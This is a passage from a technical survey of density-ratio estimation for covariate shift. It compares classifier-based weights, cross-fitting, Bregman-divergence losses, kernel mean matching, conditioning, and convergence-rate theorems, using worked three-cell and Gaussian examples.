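This means that a recalibrated classifier that separates the classes poorly tends to correct too little. It doesn't justify using an overconfident classifier, since two errors may not offset each other.

### Choosing the classifier

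Logistic regression was the best method in the table for the shift along one feature and the worst for the shift toward hard beans. In the one-feature shift, the log ratio is linear in that feature, as logistic regression assumes, and the rank correlation with the true weights was 0.98. The shift toward hard beans depends on the bean classifier's uncertainty, a complicated function of all 16 features, and the correlation fell to 0.58. Logistic regression is a sensible baseline because it has few parameters and is usually well calibrated when its form is right. When its form is wrong, the ranking is wrong too, so Platt scaling can't help.

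Boosted trees can fit interactions and thresholds without the user specifying them. They become overconfident, however, because each additional tree pushes the fitted probabilities closer to 0 or 1. A simple remedy is to stop adding trees when the held-out log loss stops improving. In the one-feature shift, this cut the weight error from 3.30 to 0.35 and raised the rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.93. Platt scaling the finished model could not have raised the rank correlation.

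Random forests, which Meghrazi and Li did not test, average the predictions of many separately grown trees. Averaging tends to keep probabilities away from 0 and 1, so the weights vary too little, and recalibration can spread them out. If every tree assigns probability 1 to an input coming from deployment, however, the forest also outputs exactly 1 and the weight is infinite.

For a neural network trained with the logistic loss on classes of equal size, the ideal score before conversion to a probability is log w(x), as *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) points out. The theoretical version of the paper's method bounds this score, which limits the weights. Flexible networks can be as overconfident as trees boosted for many rounds, and in the extreme case they separate the two samples almost perfectly.

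Meghrazi and Li also compared four classifiers on corrupted photographs, using 128 or 320 features from an image model. They again estimated how often the image model's predictions would miss the right label. The average absolute error, excluding corruptions that the classifier could detect almost perfectly, was 4.2 percentage points with boosted trees, 4.3 with boosted trees and early stopping, 4.8 with a small neural network and 5.4 with logistic regression. Without weights, the average error ranged from under 1 to almost 15 points, depending on the image model and the number of labels it could predict. The differences between classifiers are modest, and image corruption is only approximately a covariate shift.

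### Weights for points the classifier has not seen

A flexible classifier can memorize which sample each input came from. A decision tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains inputs from only one sample gives every training input a deployment probability of zero, and therefore a weight of zero. Boosted trees and neural networks also push the training weights toward zero, but less far and by uneven amounts. Isolated training inputs are the easiest to memorize, and they often lie where p is small and the true weight is large, so the weights that should be largest can shrink the most.

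Held-out weights avoid this problem, and the coverage guarantee of Mittal and Gupta requires that the weights come from data independent of the calibration sample. If unlabeled inputs from the training distribution are plentiful, one can set some aside for the domain classifier, as Meghrazi and Li did. Otherwise, cross-fitting lets every labeled example keep its place in the final analysis. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, describe the procedure:

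1. Split the training inputs and the deployment inputs into the same number of folds. Their experiments use five.
2. For each fold, train a domain classifier on the inputs of both samples that lie outside it.
3. Convert its probabilities to ratios, using the class sizes from that particular fit.
4. Apply the result only to the training inputs inside the fold.

After the last fold, every training example has a weight from a classifier that was not trained on it. Shi and colleagues also fix any clipping in advance and report it, because an analyst who chose the clip after seeing the results could use it to influence them. Duplicates also need care, because a classifier may have trained on a copy of a held-out example. Meghrazi and Li therefore kept all copies of a bean in the same fold when they recalibrated their classifiers.

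In simulations, the 95% confidence intervals of Shi and colleagues contained the true value in 92.6 to 95.6% of runs with estimated ratios, and in 93.4 to 96.0% with the true ratios and outcome models. These ranges are close, but they don't isolate the effect of cross-fitting, because the estimator also uses a model of the outcome, which removes much of the error caused by imperfect weights.

Cross-fitting may hardly matter for very simple classifiers. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) estimates a one-parameter ratio from either the calibration points or an independent sample of the same size. Across these set-ups, the theory predicts that estimating the weights changes a variance of 0.736 by between −0.019 and +0.075. A one-parameter model cannot memorize individual points, but a logistic regression on text can have thousands of parameters, one for each word or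 word pair. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* fits such a model without cross-fitting because its samples are small, and relies on a squared penalty and on clipping the largest 5% of the weights.

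## How the loss functions are related and which errors each penalizes

Least squares, KLIEP and logistic regression all fit ŵ by comparing an average over the training inputs with an average over the deployment inputs. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) showed that all three minimize the same kind of objective. They differ in how heavily they penalize an error in a large ratio compared with an equal error in a small one.

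### One objective for any convex function

Take a smooth, strictly convex function f. A tangent to its graph lies below the graph everywhere except at the point of contact. The Bregman divergence between a true ratio w and an estimate ŵ is the gap at w between the graph and the tangent drawn at ŵ:

B_f(w, ŵ) = f(w) − f(ŵ) − f′(ŵ)(w − ŵ).

It is zero when ŵ = w and positive otherwise. Averaging it over the training distribution gives

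E_p[f(w)] + E_p[f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ)] − E_p[f′(ŵ)w].

As with LSIF, we can drop the first term and turn the last one into a deployment average, because w appears there only as a multiplier. This leaves

J_f(ŵ) = E_p[f′(ŵ)ŵ − f(ŵ)] − E_q[f′(ŵ)],

which we can estimate from the two samples for any f. Most other measures of error, such as the absolute difference |ŵ − w|, don't split in this way.

| Method | f(t) | Objective, without constants | f″(w) |
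|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (t − 1)²/2 | ½E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] | 1 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[ŵ] − E_q[log ŵ] | 1/w |
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_p[log(1 + ŵ)] − E_q[log(ŵ/(1 + ŵ))] | 1/(w(1 + w)) |

KLIEP's constraint, E_p[ŵ] = 1, is missing from the table because minimizing the objective enforces it. If we multiply ŵ by a constant c, the objective becomes cE_p[ŵ] − log c plus terms without c. This expression is smallest when cE_p[ŵ] = 1. The logistic objective is the log loss of a domain classifier with equal class weights, written in terms of the ratio ŵ instead of the probability ŵ/(1 + ŵ).

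### Which errors cost most

When ŵ is close to w, the divergence is approximately ½f″(w)(ŵ − w)², so each method minimizes a squared error weighted by f″(w).

| True ratio | Least squares | KLIEP | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

Averaging over training inputs adds to this imbalance. In the three-cell example, this averaging alone means that least squares penalizes an error in C's weight only a sixth as much as an equal error in A's. The fraction falls to 1/90 under KLIEP and 1/405 under logistic regression. For the model with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, however, an error of 1 in any of the three weights changes the estimated deployment loss by 0.06. All three methods therefore put too little emphasis on errors in C's weight for estimating that loss, and logistic regression puts the least.

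With unlimited data and a flexible enough form for ŵ, the choice of loss makes no difference, because the true ratio minimizes every one of these objectives. The choice matters when ŵ cannot represent the true ratio. For example, the true weights of A, B and C are not evenly spaced. Suppose we require the fitted weights to be evenly spaced, and fit them with each loss to samples that match the true shares.

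| Loss | A | B | C | Estimated deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Least squares | 0.11 | 1.89 | 3.67 | 0.34 |
| KLIEP | 0.30 | 1.70 | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.79 | 0.28 |

Least squares comes closest in C and gets A wrong by a factor of three. The logistic fit nearly matches A and gives C little more than half its true weight. (Its weights average 0.94, and rescaling them raises the estimated loss to 0.30.)

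The penalties compare differently when every cell has the same percentage error. KLIEP's penalty is then proportional to the deployment share, q. The least squares penalty is proportional to qw, which is 0.07 in A and 2.5 in C. The logistic regression penalty is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is 0.15 in A and 0.08 in C. With samples of equal size, pq/(p + q) is also roughly proportional to how precisely the counts in a cell determine its ratio. This helps explain why logistic regression is so efficient when its form is right, since it penalizes errors most in the cells where the data are most informative. Least squares penalizes errors most in C, where the training data are scarcest, so an analyst who needs accurate large weights has to accept noisier estimates.

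For larger errors, the penalty also depends on the direction of the error. If the true ratio is 5, least squares penalizes doubling it four times as much as halving it (12.5 against 3.1). Logistic regression penalizes doubling slightly less than halving (0.17 against 0.23). Least squares therefore discourages extreme weights more strongly.

The sample sizes also affect how heavily ordinary logistic regression weights errors at different density ratios. If there are r deployment inputs for each training input and the classes are not reweighted, f″(w) becomes 1/(w(1 + rw)). With r = 10, an error at a ratio of 5 gets 1/177 of the weight of the same error at a ratio of 1/3, compared with 1/68 when the samples are equal in size. Giving both classes equal total weight during fitting restores the weighting for equal samples.

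### Classification losses and ratio losses

Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, extended the connection from logistic regression to almost every loss that people use to estimate class probabilities. Their condition is that the loss is strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Write −h(u) for the smallest expected loss attainable when the true probability is u. For equal class sizes, they proved that

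excess classification loss = ½E_p[B_g(w, ŵ)], with g(t) = (1 + t) h(t/(1 + t)).

Reducing the classification loss therefore always reduces a Bregman divergence to the true ratio, even though the odds formula magnifies errors in probabilities near 1. For log loss, h(u) = u log u + (1 − u) log(1 − u), and g is the logistic function in the table above. Conversely, KLIEP and least squares are proper classification losses in which the score is the ratio ŵ and the probability is ŵ/(1 + ŵ). Hines and Miles show that the correspondence is one to one, and *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) extends the result to more than two classes, so one classifier can estimate several ratios at once.

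The formula also shows how heavily a classification loss penalizes errors at different ratios, because g″(t) = h″(t/(1 + t))/(1 + t)³. Dividing by (1 + t)³ gives more weight to errors at small ratios. Squared error on the probabilities penalizes errors equally at all probabilities, but it penalizes an error at a ratio of 1/3 about 91 times as much as an equal error at a ratio of 5.

Menon and Ong see a case for weighting all ratios equally, as least squares does, citing a result by Cortes and colleagues (2008) that bounds the harm from estimated weights by their expected squared error. Menon and Ong's own experiments don't show a clear advantage for equal weighting. They compared losses on Shimodaira's cubic regression problem and on product reviews, training on books and testing on electronics. The table shows normalized squared error for the regression and one minus the AUC for the reviews,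 averaged over 25 trials.

| Loss used for the weights | Cubic regression | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.27 | 0.158 |
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.202 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.132 |
| KLIEP | 0.69 | 0.150 |
| Least squares, negative values set to zero | 0.70 | 0.137 |
| Least squares, constrained to be non-negative | 0.77 | 0.150 |
| Power loss, f″ proportional to w | 1.11 | 0.154 |

The power loss, the only loss here that emphasizes large ratios, did worse than logistic regression on both tasks. But these experiments don't isolate the effect of f″. Each loss used its own form for the ratio, such as an exponential for logistic regression and a linear function for least squares, and all of them used the same penalty strength. The two least-squares versions have identical f″, yet their results differ by about as much as those of many other pairs.

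### Designing a loss for large ratios

We can also decide which errors matter most and derive a loss from that choice. Zellinger (2024) proved in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* that f and the function that converts a classifier's score into a ratio together determine the classification loss, up to terms that don't affect the fit. Converting the score with the inverse of f′ makes that loss convex. Zellinger used this method to build losses in which f″ grows with the ratio w, either as a power of w or as e^(2w).

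The clearest gain comes from an example with unlimited data, in which the estimated ratio has to take the form kx² + d although the true ratio is a step function. Zellinger used the estimates as weights in a polynomial regression. The exponential version gave a squared error of just under 0.040 on the deployment distribution, compared with just over 0.067 for logistic weights. As expected, its error on the training distribution was slightly higher, at 0.798 against 0.778.

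The gains on real data are much smaller. Zellinger used the weights to select or combine neural networks trained with 11 domain adaptation methods. When the weights determined how to combine networks, average accuracy was:

| Data | Exponential version | Kernel least squares | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 78.9% | 78.1% | 77.4% |
| Motion sensors | 72.2% | 71.7% | 71.3% |
| Images | 52.2% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

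When the weights were used to select a single network, the exponential version was within 0.2 percentage points of the best alternative on all three datasets. The spread over random initializations was usually a percentage point or more, so only the result for combining networks on reviews looks like a real improvement.

The exponential loss can also penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. If the true ratio is 5, it penalizes an estimate of 10 about 200,000 times as much as an estimate of 2.5. Zellinger found that this keeps the estimates from becoming extremely large in samples of ten points, but also makes them flatter. An estimator trained with a loss that emphasizes large ratios can therefore still underestimate them. How much data these losses need is an open question.

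### What the power divergence guards against

Sugiyama and colleagues added a robust member to the family, the power divergence, with f(t) = (t^(1+α) − t)/α for α > 0. It approaches KLIEP's divergence as α falls to zero, and at α = 1 it is twice the least-squares one. Its f″ is proportional to w^(α−1), so for α above 1 it also emphasizes large ratios. (Zellinger's loss with f″ = w is the same as Menon and Ong's power loss, which corresponds to α = 2.)

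The power divergence is meant to protect the fit against outliers. It multiplies the influence each input would have under KLIEP by ŵ(x)^α. With α = 1, a stray deployment input where the estimated ratio is 0.01 has a hundredth of the influence it would have under KLIEP.

Sugiyama and colleagues tested this with 300 inputs in each sample, replacing up to 30% of the deployment inputs with outliers. KLIEP was more accurate when there were few outliers, but its error grew quickly as their share rose. The error of uLSIF grew slowly, although it varied more from run to run. The test measured error with the divergence that KLIEP minimizes, which gave KLIEP an advantage.

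This protection depends on the estimated ratio being small at the outlier. In the earlier example, where a stray deployment input had its own kernel, the estimated ratio at that input was about 300, so a larger α increases its influence. This is why unpenalized least squares did worse than KLIEP.

A robust loss can also discount deployment inputs that matter. In another test, 30% of the deployment inputs came from a second, broader group, which produced a lower second peak in the true ratio. As α rose from 0 to 3, the estimate captured less and less of that peak. This is desirable if the second group is contamination, but under covariate shift it could be a genuine group of patients. Sugiyama and colleagues leave the choice of α open, and their objective is not convex for α above 1. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) also uses KLIEP's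 member of the family as its non-robust starting point.

### Kernel mean matching and least squares

KMM has no f of its own, but it solves the same equation as kernel uLSIF, which searches the whole RKHS for ŵ. At the minimum of the unpenalized least-squares objective, a small change to ŵ in the direction of any function v in the RKHS leaves the objective unchanged to first order. This means that

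E_p[ŵ(x)v(x)] = E_q[v(x)] for every v in the space.

By the reproducing rule, this holds exactly when the weighted training mean vector equals μ_q, which is KMM's condition. The difference between the two mean vectors is the gradient of the least-squares objective. Least squares minimizes that objective by finding the point where the gradient is zero. *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* shows that KMM instead minimizes half the squared length of the gradient.

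Que and Belkin, in *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem*, treat the same condition as an integral equation for the unknown ratio and note that the remaining mismatch can be measured in several norms. In the three-cell example, let d be the error in a cell's weighted share. The penalty for that error is proportional to d²/p under least squares, d² under KMM, and pd² in Que and Belkin's main version, which averages the squared mismatch over the training inputs. Least squares therefore penalizes an error of 0.05 in C's share six times as much as the same error in A's, KMM penalizes the two equally, and Que and Belkin's version penalizes the error in C's share a sixth as much. They also add a penalty on the RKHS norm of ŵ, which stabilizes the solution and produces a function that applies to new inputs.

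The choice of norm matters only if something prevents an exact match. Sugiyama and colleagues show that least squares and KMM give identical weights when there is one kernel per training input and no penalty or constraints. In the earlier example with C's weight capped at 3 and ε = 0, KMM raised A's weight by 0.17 and B's by 0.33. Least squares would raise both by 0.22, with the same estimated loss.

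### Numerical stability

Minimizing the size of a function's gradient is numerically harder than minimizing the function itself. The usual measure of difficulty is the condition number of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. When it is large, the objective is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so iterative solvers converge slowly and rounding errors grow. For a quadratic function with matrix A, the squared gradient has matrix A², up to a constant, so its condition number is the square of the original.

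*Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* compares several kernel methods on normally distributed data in ten dimensions. "KMM as a function" means a version that fits ŵ(x) instead of a list of weights. The condition numbers are for 500 inputs per sample, and the times are for 6,000.

| Method | Condition number | Solution time |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel least squares, reduced form | 270 | 72 s |
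| Original KMM | 6.5 million | not timed |
| Kernel least squares | 1.7 billion | 108 s |
| Kernel estimator with Kullback–Leibler loss | 13 billion | 2,719 s |
| KMM as a function | 460 billion | 1,092 s |

The reduced form has the same solution as kernel least squares but removes one factor of the kernel matrix from the equations. With a Gaussian kernel, the reduced form's condition number can't exceed 1 + 1/λ, where λ is the penalty strength. The paper proves that, within this family of losses, only a quadratic one allows the reduction. It also proves that least squares has the smallest worst-case condition number, because the second derivative of its loss doesn't depend on the fitted ratio. *Computational complexity of kernel-based density-ratio estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2013), a later version of the analysis, also finds that kernel least squares is better conditioned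 than the other estimators in the family.

These results concern how easily a computer finds the minimum, which can still be far from the true ratio even when the problem is well conditioned. They are also less damaging to KMM than they first appear, because the original KMM is better conditioned than plain kernel least squares and worse conditioned only than the reduced form of kernel least squares.

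## Consistency and rates of convergence

A density-ratio estimator is consistent if its estimate approaches the true ratio as the samples grow, which good conditioning alone does not guarantee. Its rate of convergence describes how fast the error falls with the sample size n. An error of order n^(−1/2), the usual rate for an average, halves with four times the data, while an error of order n^(−1/4) needs sixteen times the data to halve.

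The published theorems bound three different errors. The first is the error of the function ŵ(x), averaged over the training distribution. The second is the error of the n weights at the training points. The third is the error of the deployment average, which is the gap between a weighted average of training outputs (or losses) and the true average in deployment.

An accurate function guarantees an accurate average, because

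|E_p[(ŵ(x) − w(x))L(x)]| ≤ ‖ŵ − w‖ × ‖L‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root mean square over the training distribution. The reverse doesn't hold. In the three-cell example, moving all of C's weight onto one of its ten examples leaves the estimated average of L(x) at exactly 0.38. But the root mean squared error of the weights is then 4.7, and the effective sample size falls from 35 to 4.

### What matching the means proves

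The basic theorem about KMM concerns the true weights. Suppose the kernel never exceeds 1 and the true ratio never exceeds B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the truly weighted training mean vector and the deployment sample's mean vector is at most

√[2(B²/n + 1/m) log(2/δ)].

Yu and Szepesvári derive this form, a slightly tighter version of an earlier bound by Gretton and colleagues. The bound is loose in small samples. For the three cells with 100 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, the 95% bound is 1.36, while the typical distance is about 0.16. Even without weights, the two mean vectors are only 0.57 apart. With a hundred times as much data, the bound falls to 0.14.

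If the true weights satisfy KMM's constraints, KMM's weights match the means at least as well as the true weights do. The two weighted mean vectors therefore differ by at most twice the bound. This limits the error in the weighted average of any function in the RKHS, but not the error in any single weight, as the uneven weights in C showed.

### The deployment average under KMM

Yu and Szepesvári study how well KMM's weighted average of the training outputs estimates the average output in deployment. The output can be a trained model's loss, so the result also applies to ranking several classifiers for a new setting. They assume that inputs lie in a closed and bounded region, outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true ratio is at most B. They also drop KMM's constraint on the average weight.

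The regression function f(x) is the average output at x. Part of the error is sampling noise, of order B/√n. The rest comes from errors in the weights and equals the average of (ŵᵢ − w(xᵢ))f(xᵢ) over the training examples. If f lies in the RKHS, this average is at most 2‖f‖ times the bound above, where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. The total error is then of order n^(−1/2) + m^(−1/2), even if the individual weights do not converge.

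If f lies outside the RKHS, the proof replaces it with a nearby function inside. Allowing that function a larger norm R brings it closer to f but multiplies the effect of the mismatch by R. Suppose the best approximation error falls like R^(−θ/2), where θ is larger for functions better suited to the kernel. Balancing the two effects gives an error of order n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) + m^(−θ/(2θ+4)). The exponent is 1/4 at θ = 2. At θ = 1 it is 1/6, which means that halving the error takes 64 times as much data. KMM has no setting that depends on θ, so it can be run without knowing θ and still get this rate.

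The Gaussian kernel can do much worse because, under mild conditions, it approximates f at a polynomial rate only if f is infinitely differentiable. For a function with a kink, such as a dose response that levels off abruptly, the error is guaranteed to fall only like a power of 1/log N, where N is the smaller of n and m. If that power is 1, halving the bound requires squaring N, for example from a thousand to a million. Yu and Szepesvári take this as a warning about the choice of kernel. Their results are upper bounds, and they don't know whether the intermediate rate can be improved to n^(−1/2).

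They also compare KMM with an unweighted method that fits f to the training data by regularized least squares, then averages the predictions over the deployment inputs. They call this the plug-in estimator, though it involves no density estimates. Its error bound is of order m^(−1/2) + √B n^(−3θ/(12θ+16)). As θ grows, the dependence on n approaches n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for KMM. Choosing the penalty also requires knowing θ.

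Two upper bounds are not enough to support Yu and Szepesvári's conclusion that KMM is superior. The bound for the regression method uses the root mean squared error of the fitted function, even though positive and negative errors cancel in an average. It also depends less on B and on the number of deployment inputs than the KMM bound does. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, note that KMM does not always perform better in practice.

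### Rates for the ratio function

For methods that return a function ŵ(x), the guarantees apply to the function itself. In the table, γ measures the complexity of the class of candidate functions, and d is the number of input dimensions.

| Method | Condition on the true ratio | Error measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLIEP | Between two positive constants | Hellinger distance | N^(−1/(2+γ)), plus approximation error |
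| Kernel uLSIF | In the RKHS | Root mean square | Just slower than N^(−1/(2+γ)) |
| Que and Belkin's estimator | Two square-integrable derivatives | Root mean square | n^(−1/(7+d)) |

The constant γ, between 0 and 2, limits how rich the function class can be. Take the shortest list of functions such that every candidate lies within ε of one on the list. The logarithm of its length may grow no faster than (1/ε)^γ. A richer class needs a longer list and gives the estimator more ways to fit noise, so the exponent of the convergence rate falls from nearly 1/2 for γ near 0 to nearly 1/4 for γ near 2. By a standard result, functions with *a* derivatives in *d* dimensions have γ = *d*/*a*, so in twenty dimensions γ < 2 requires more than ten derivatives.

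Sugiyama and colleagues proved the KLIEP result for samples of equal size. They measured error by the Hellinger distance, the root mean square of √ŵ − √w, because the logarithm in KLIEP's objective has no lower bound near zero, which makes the usual proof techniques fail. The Hellinger distance is less sensitive to large ratios than squared error, but it still limits the error in the deployment average. If both ŵ and w average one, a Hellinger distance of 0.05 changes the estimated average of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most 0.1.

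The approximation error in the table is the distance from the true ratio to the best function that KLIEP's kernels can form. Sugiyama and colleagues work out one case in which this error is negligible, where the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the deployment density stays above a positive constant, and the true ratio is itself a mixture of Gaussian kernels of the width used in the fit. The result then holds for any γ above zero, so the rate is close to N^(−1/2).

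Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2011), in *Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation*, proved a convergence rate for kernel uLSIF. If the penalty λ shrinks toward zero more slowly than N^(−2/(2+γ)), the error is of order √λ. Setting negative estimates to zero never increases the error. Unlike the KLIEP theorem, this theorem allows the ratio to reach zero, so training data may include kinds of input that never occur in deployment.

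Both theorems exclude the Gaussian example because its ratio, exp(x − 1/2), is unbounded. Kernel uLSIF's condition also excludes some bounded ratios. A Gaussian RKHS contains no constant function other than zero, so with that kernel the theorem doesn't cover the case of no shift, where the ratio is 1 everywhere.

The assumption also explains how kernel uLSIF can approach a rate of N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. With a Gaussian kernel on a bounded region, every γ above zero is allowed, but only because functions in that RKHS are extremely smooth. Que and Belkin assume much less, requiring bounded densities and two square-integrable derivatives for both q/p and q/p². Halving their error bound takes 2^(7+d) times as much data, which is 256 times in one dimension and about 131,000 times in ten. If the data lie on a smooth surface inside a larger space, d is essentially the dimension of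 the surface, which makes the result more hopeful for images or text.

### A fixed set of bumps

Faster rates are possible when the number of coefficients stays fixed. With a fixed set of basis functions, KLIEP's coefficients converge at rate N^(−1/2) to those of the best available combination, which may differ from the true ratio.

For uLSIF with fixed bumps and a fixed λ, Kanamori and colleagues derived a learning curve in which the expected value of the objective J is its limit plus a constant divided by n. They also showed that the probability of setting the wrong coefficients to zero falls exponentially in N. The limit includes the bias from the penalty, which more data does not remove. For the three cells with λ = 0.1, C's weight converges to 2.5.

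The theorem requires m to grow faster than n². Taken literally, this condition would require well over a million deployment inputs for 1,000 training examples. It makes the noise in the deployment averages negligible, so only the training sample appears in the formula.

The three cells suggest that such an imbalance isn't necessary in practice. With λ = 0, the learning curve gives an excess in J of about 11.6/n, and 97% of it comes from C. The same kind of calculation for the deployment sample gives about 1.7/m. With 100 inputs in each sample, the deployment inputs contribute only an eighth of the total. Here, collecting more training inputs, especially in C, would help more than collecting more deployment inputs.

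### When the log-linear model is right, and when it is wrong

Logistic regression also has a fixed number of coefficients and converges at rate N^(−1/2) if log w(x) is linear in its features. According to lecture slides by Sugiyama and colleagues, it has the minimum asymptotic variance in that case. This holds among methods that assume only the form of the ratio. Estimating the two densities separately can achieve a lower variance if their forms are also known, which is why it comes first in the ranking by Kanamori and colleagues for exponential families.

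The Gaussian example shows how large the differences are. The true log ratio is x − 1/2, and each method estimates its slope, which is 1. The table gives the large-sample variance of each estimate when both samples contain N inputs.

| Method | Variance of the slope | Standard error at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of the two sample means | 2/N | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 3.05/N | 0.055 |
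| Log-linear KLIEP | 6.44/N | 0.080 |

KLIEP needs about twice as much data as logistic regression to reach the same accuracy. It matches the deployment mean to a training mean weighted by ŵ, and a few training inputs far to the right dominate that weighted mean. Logistic regression gives those inputs much less influence.

When the model is wrong, KLIEP ranks first instead in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the methods differ in bias. Each converges to a different wrong ratio, and more data can't remove the difference. KLIEP converges to the best candidate by that divergence, so no other method restricted to the same candidates can beat it in the limit. The ranking can change under other measures. When we forced the three cells' weights to be evenly spaced, for example, least squares came closer to the true deployment loss than KLIEP did.

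### Saturation and iterated regularization

A smoother ratio should be easier to estimate, but for some methods extra smoothness stops helping beyond a certain point. This effect, called saturation, comes from the way a squared penalty shrinks the estimate.

The kernel splits the ratio into components, each with an eigenvalue t that measures how strongly the data determine that component. With a squared penalty of strength λ, the estimate recovers a fraction t/(t + λ) of each component. In the three-cell example, the eigenvalues are the cells' training shares, so uLSIF most shrinks the weight of C, which has the smallest share.

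Smoothness means that components with small eigenvalues are small. If a component with eigenvalue t has size at most t^s, the penalty's bias is at most the largest value of t^s λ/(t + λ). For s up to 1, this is of order λ^s, so smoother ratios have less bias. For s above 1, it stays of order λ, because even a component with t = 1 loses a share of about λ. The best rate for the root mean squared error is N^(−s/(2s+1)), which is N^(−4/9) for a ratio with s = 4, but a method that saturates at s = 1 only reaches N^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the errors with 10,000 inputs are 0.017 at the best rate and 0.046 at the saturated one.

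Iterated regularization repairs this by fitting several times. Each round penalizes the distance from the previous estimate instead of the distance from zero. For uLSIF without the non-negativity step, round k solves

(H + λI)aₖ = h + λaₖ₋₁, starting from a₀ = 0.

After k rounds, the missing share is [λ/(t + λ)]^k, so saturation begins only at s = k. With λ = 0.1, the weights in the three cells quickly approach the true ratio.

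| Rounds | A | B | C | Estimated deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 4.38 | 0.34 |
| True ratio | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 |

Lowering λ in a single fit also reduces the bias, but it lets in more noise than a second round does. For a component with t = 0.5, two rounds at λ = 0.1 leave out 1/36 of it, and a single fit needs λ = 0.014 to match that. For a poorly determined component with t = 0.001, which is mostly noise, that single fit keeps 6.5% and the two rounds keep 2%. The gain depends on the ratio being smooth, and the number of rounds is one more setting to choose.

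Liu and colleagues describe two alternatives that don't saturate. One fits by gradient descent and stops early, and the other discards every component whose eigenvalue is below a cutoff.

### Ratios with no upper limit

Most of the theorems above assume a bounded ratio. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the relative ratio w_α, which never exceeds 1/α and can therefore lie in an RKHS. They cap the estimate just below 1/α, then convert it back with

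w(x) = (1 − α)w_α(x) / (1 − αw_α(x)).

In cell C with α = 0.5, the relative ratio is 5/3. The formula converts this to (0.5 × 5/3)/(1 − 5/6) = 5, the correct value. Capping the relative ratio at D/(αD + 1 − α) caps the final ratio at D. With D = 3, the cap on the relative ratio is 1.5, which converts back to 3.

The conversion magnifies errors. If the estimate in C is 1.75 instead of 1.67, an error of 5%, the weight becomes 7 instead of 5. Domain classifiers have the same problem near a probability of 1, because αw_α(x) is the probability that an input comes from deployment when deployment supplies a share α of the pool, and the conversion is the odds formula. The magnification grows roughly with the square of the ratio, so the cap D has to rise slowly as data accumulate.

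Their theorems assume a bounded input region and make two further assumptions:

- The average of w(x)^r over the training distribution is finite for some r above 2. This allows unbounded ratios such as −log x, which arises when training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the deployment density is −log x.
- The relative ratio has smoothness s of at least 1/2, in the sense used for saturation, and s doesn't exceed the method's saturation point.

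With N unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the relative ratio's error is of order N^(−s/(2s+1)), the best possible rate under these assumptions. Converting this to a bound for the ordinary ratio multiplies the exponent by 1 − 4/r, so the bound shrinks as N grows only if r is above 4, although the theorem formally allows any r above 2. With s = 1, the converted rate is N^(−1/6) for r = 8 and approaches N^(−1/3) as r grows.

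If every moment is finite, we can choose r as large as we like, but the constant in the bound grows with r. For the ratio −log x, the constant includes the square root of r!, which is about 200 for r = 8 and 4.6 million for r = 16.

The theorem also requires at least 82,000 inputs from each distribution when s = 1, the kernel equals 1 at zero distance and the confidence level is 95%. At that sample size, the prescribed cap D = N^(2s/(r(2s+1))) is only 2.6 for r = 8, which would still cut cell C's weight of 5 almost in half. The theorem shows that unbounded ratios can be estimated consistently, but its formula for D is a poor guide to practice.

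### From the ratio to the final model

Errors in the estimated ratio carry over to the model trained with it. Liu and colleagues analyze weighted kernel regression with n labeled examples and measure its error over the deployment distribution. If the regression function has smoothness u, the best possible rate is n^(−u/(2u+1)), and regression with the true ratio nearly attains it.

For an estimated ratio whose moments are all finite, they prove nearly the same rate for every u from 1/2 up to the regression method's saturation point. The result assumes that each unlabeled sample has at least n^(1+1/(2s)) inputs. With 1,000 labeled examples, that is about 32,000 inputs from each distribution for s = 1 and a million for s = 1/2, and the theorem may require even larger samples. If the unlabeled samples are only as large as the labeled one, the guaranteed rate slows most for rough regression functions.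 With s = 1 and u = 1/2, it slows from about n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/6).

The coefficients of a simple parametric model normally converge at rate n^(−1/2), which makes standard confidence intervals possible. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that the slower convergence rate of the estimated density ratio can carry over to the coefficients.

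The remedy is to combine the weights with a flexible estimate f̂ of the regression function. For the deployment average, the combined estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) + (1/m) Σⱼ f̂(zⱼ).

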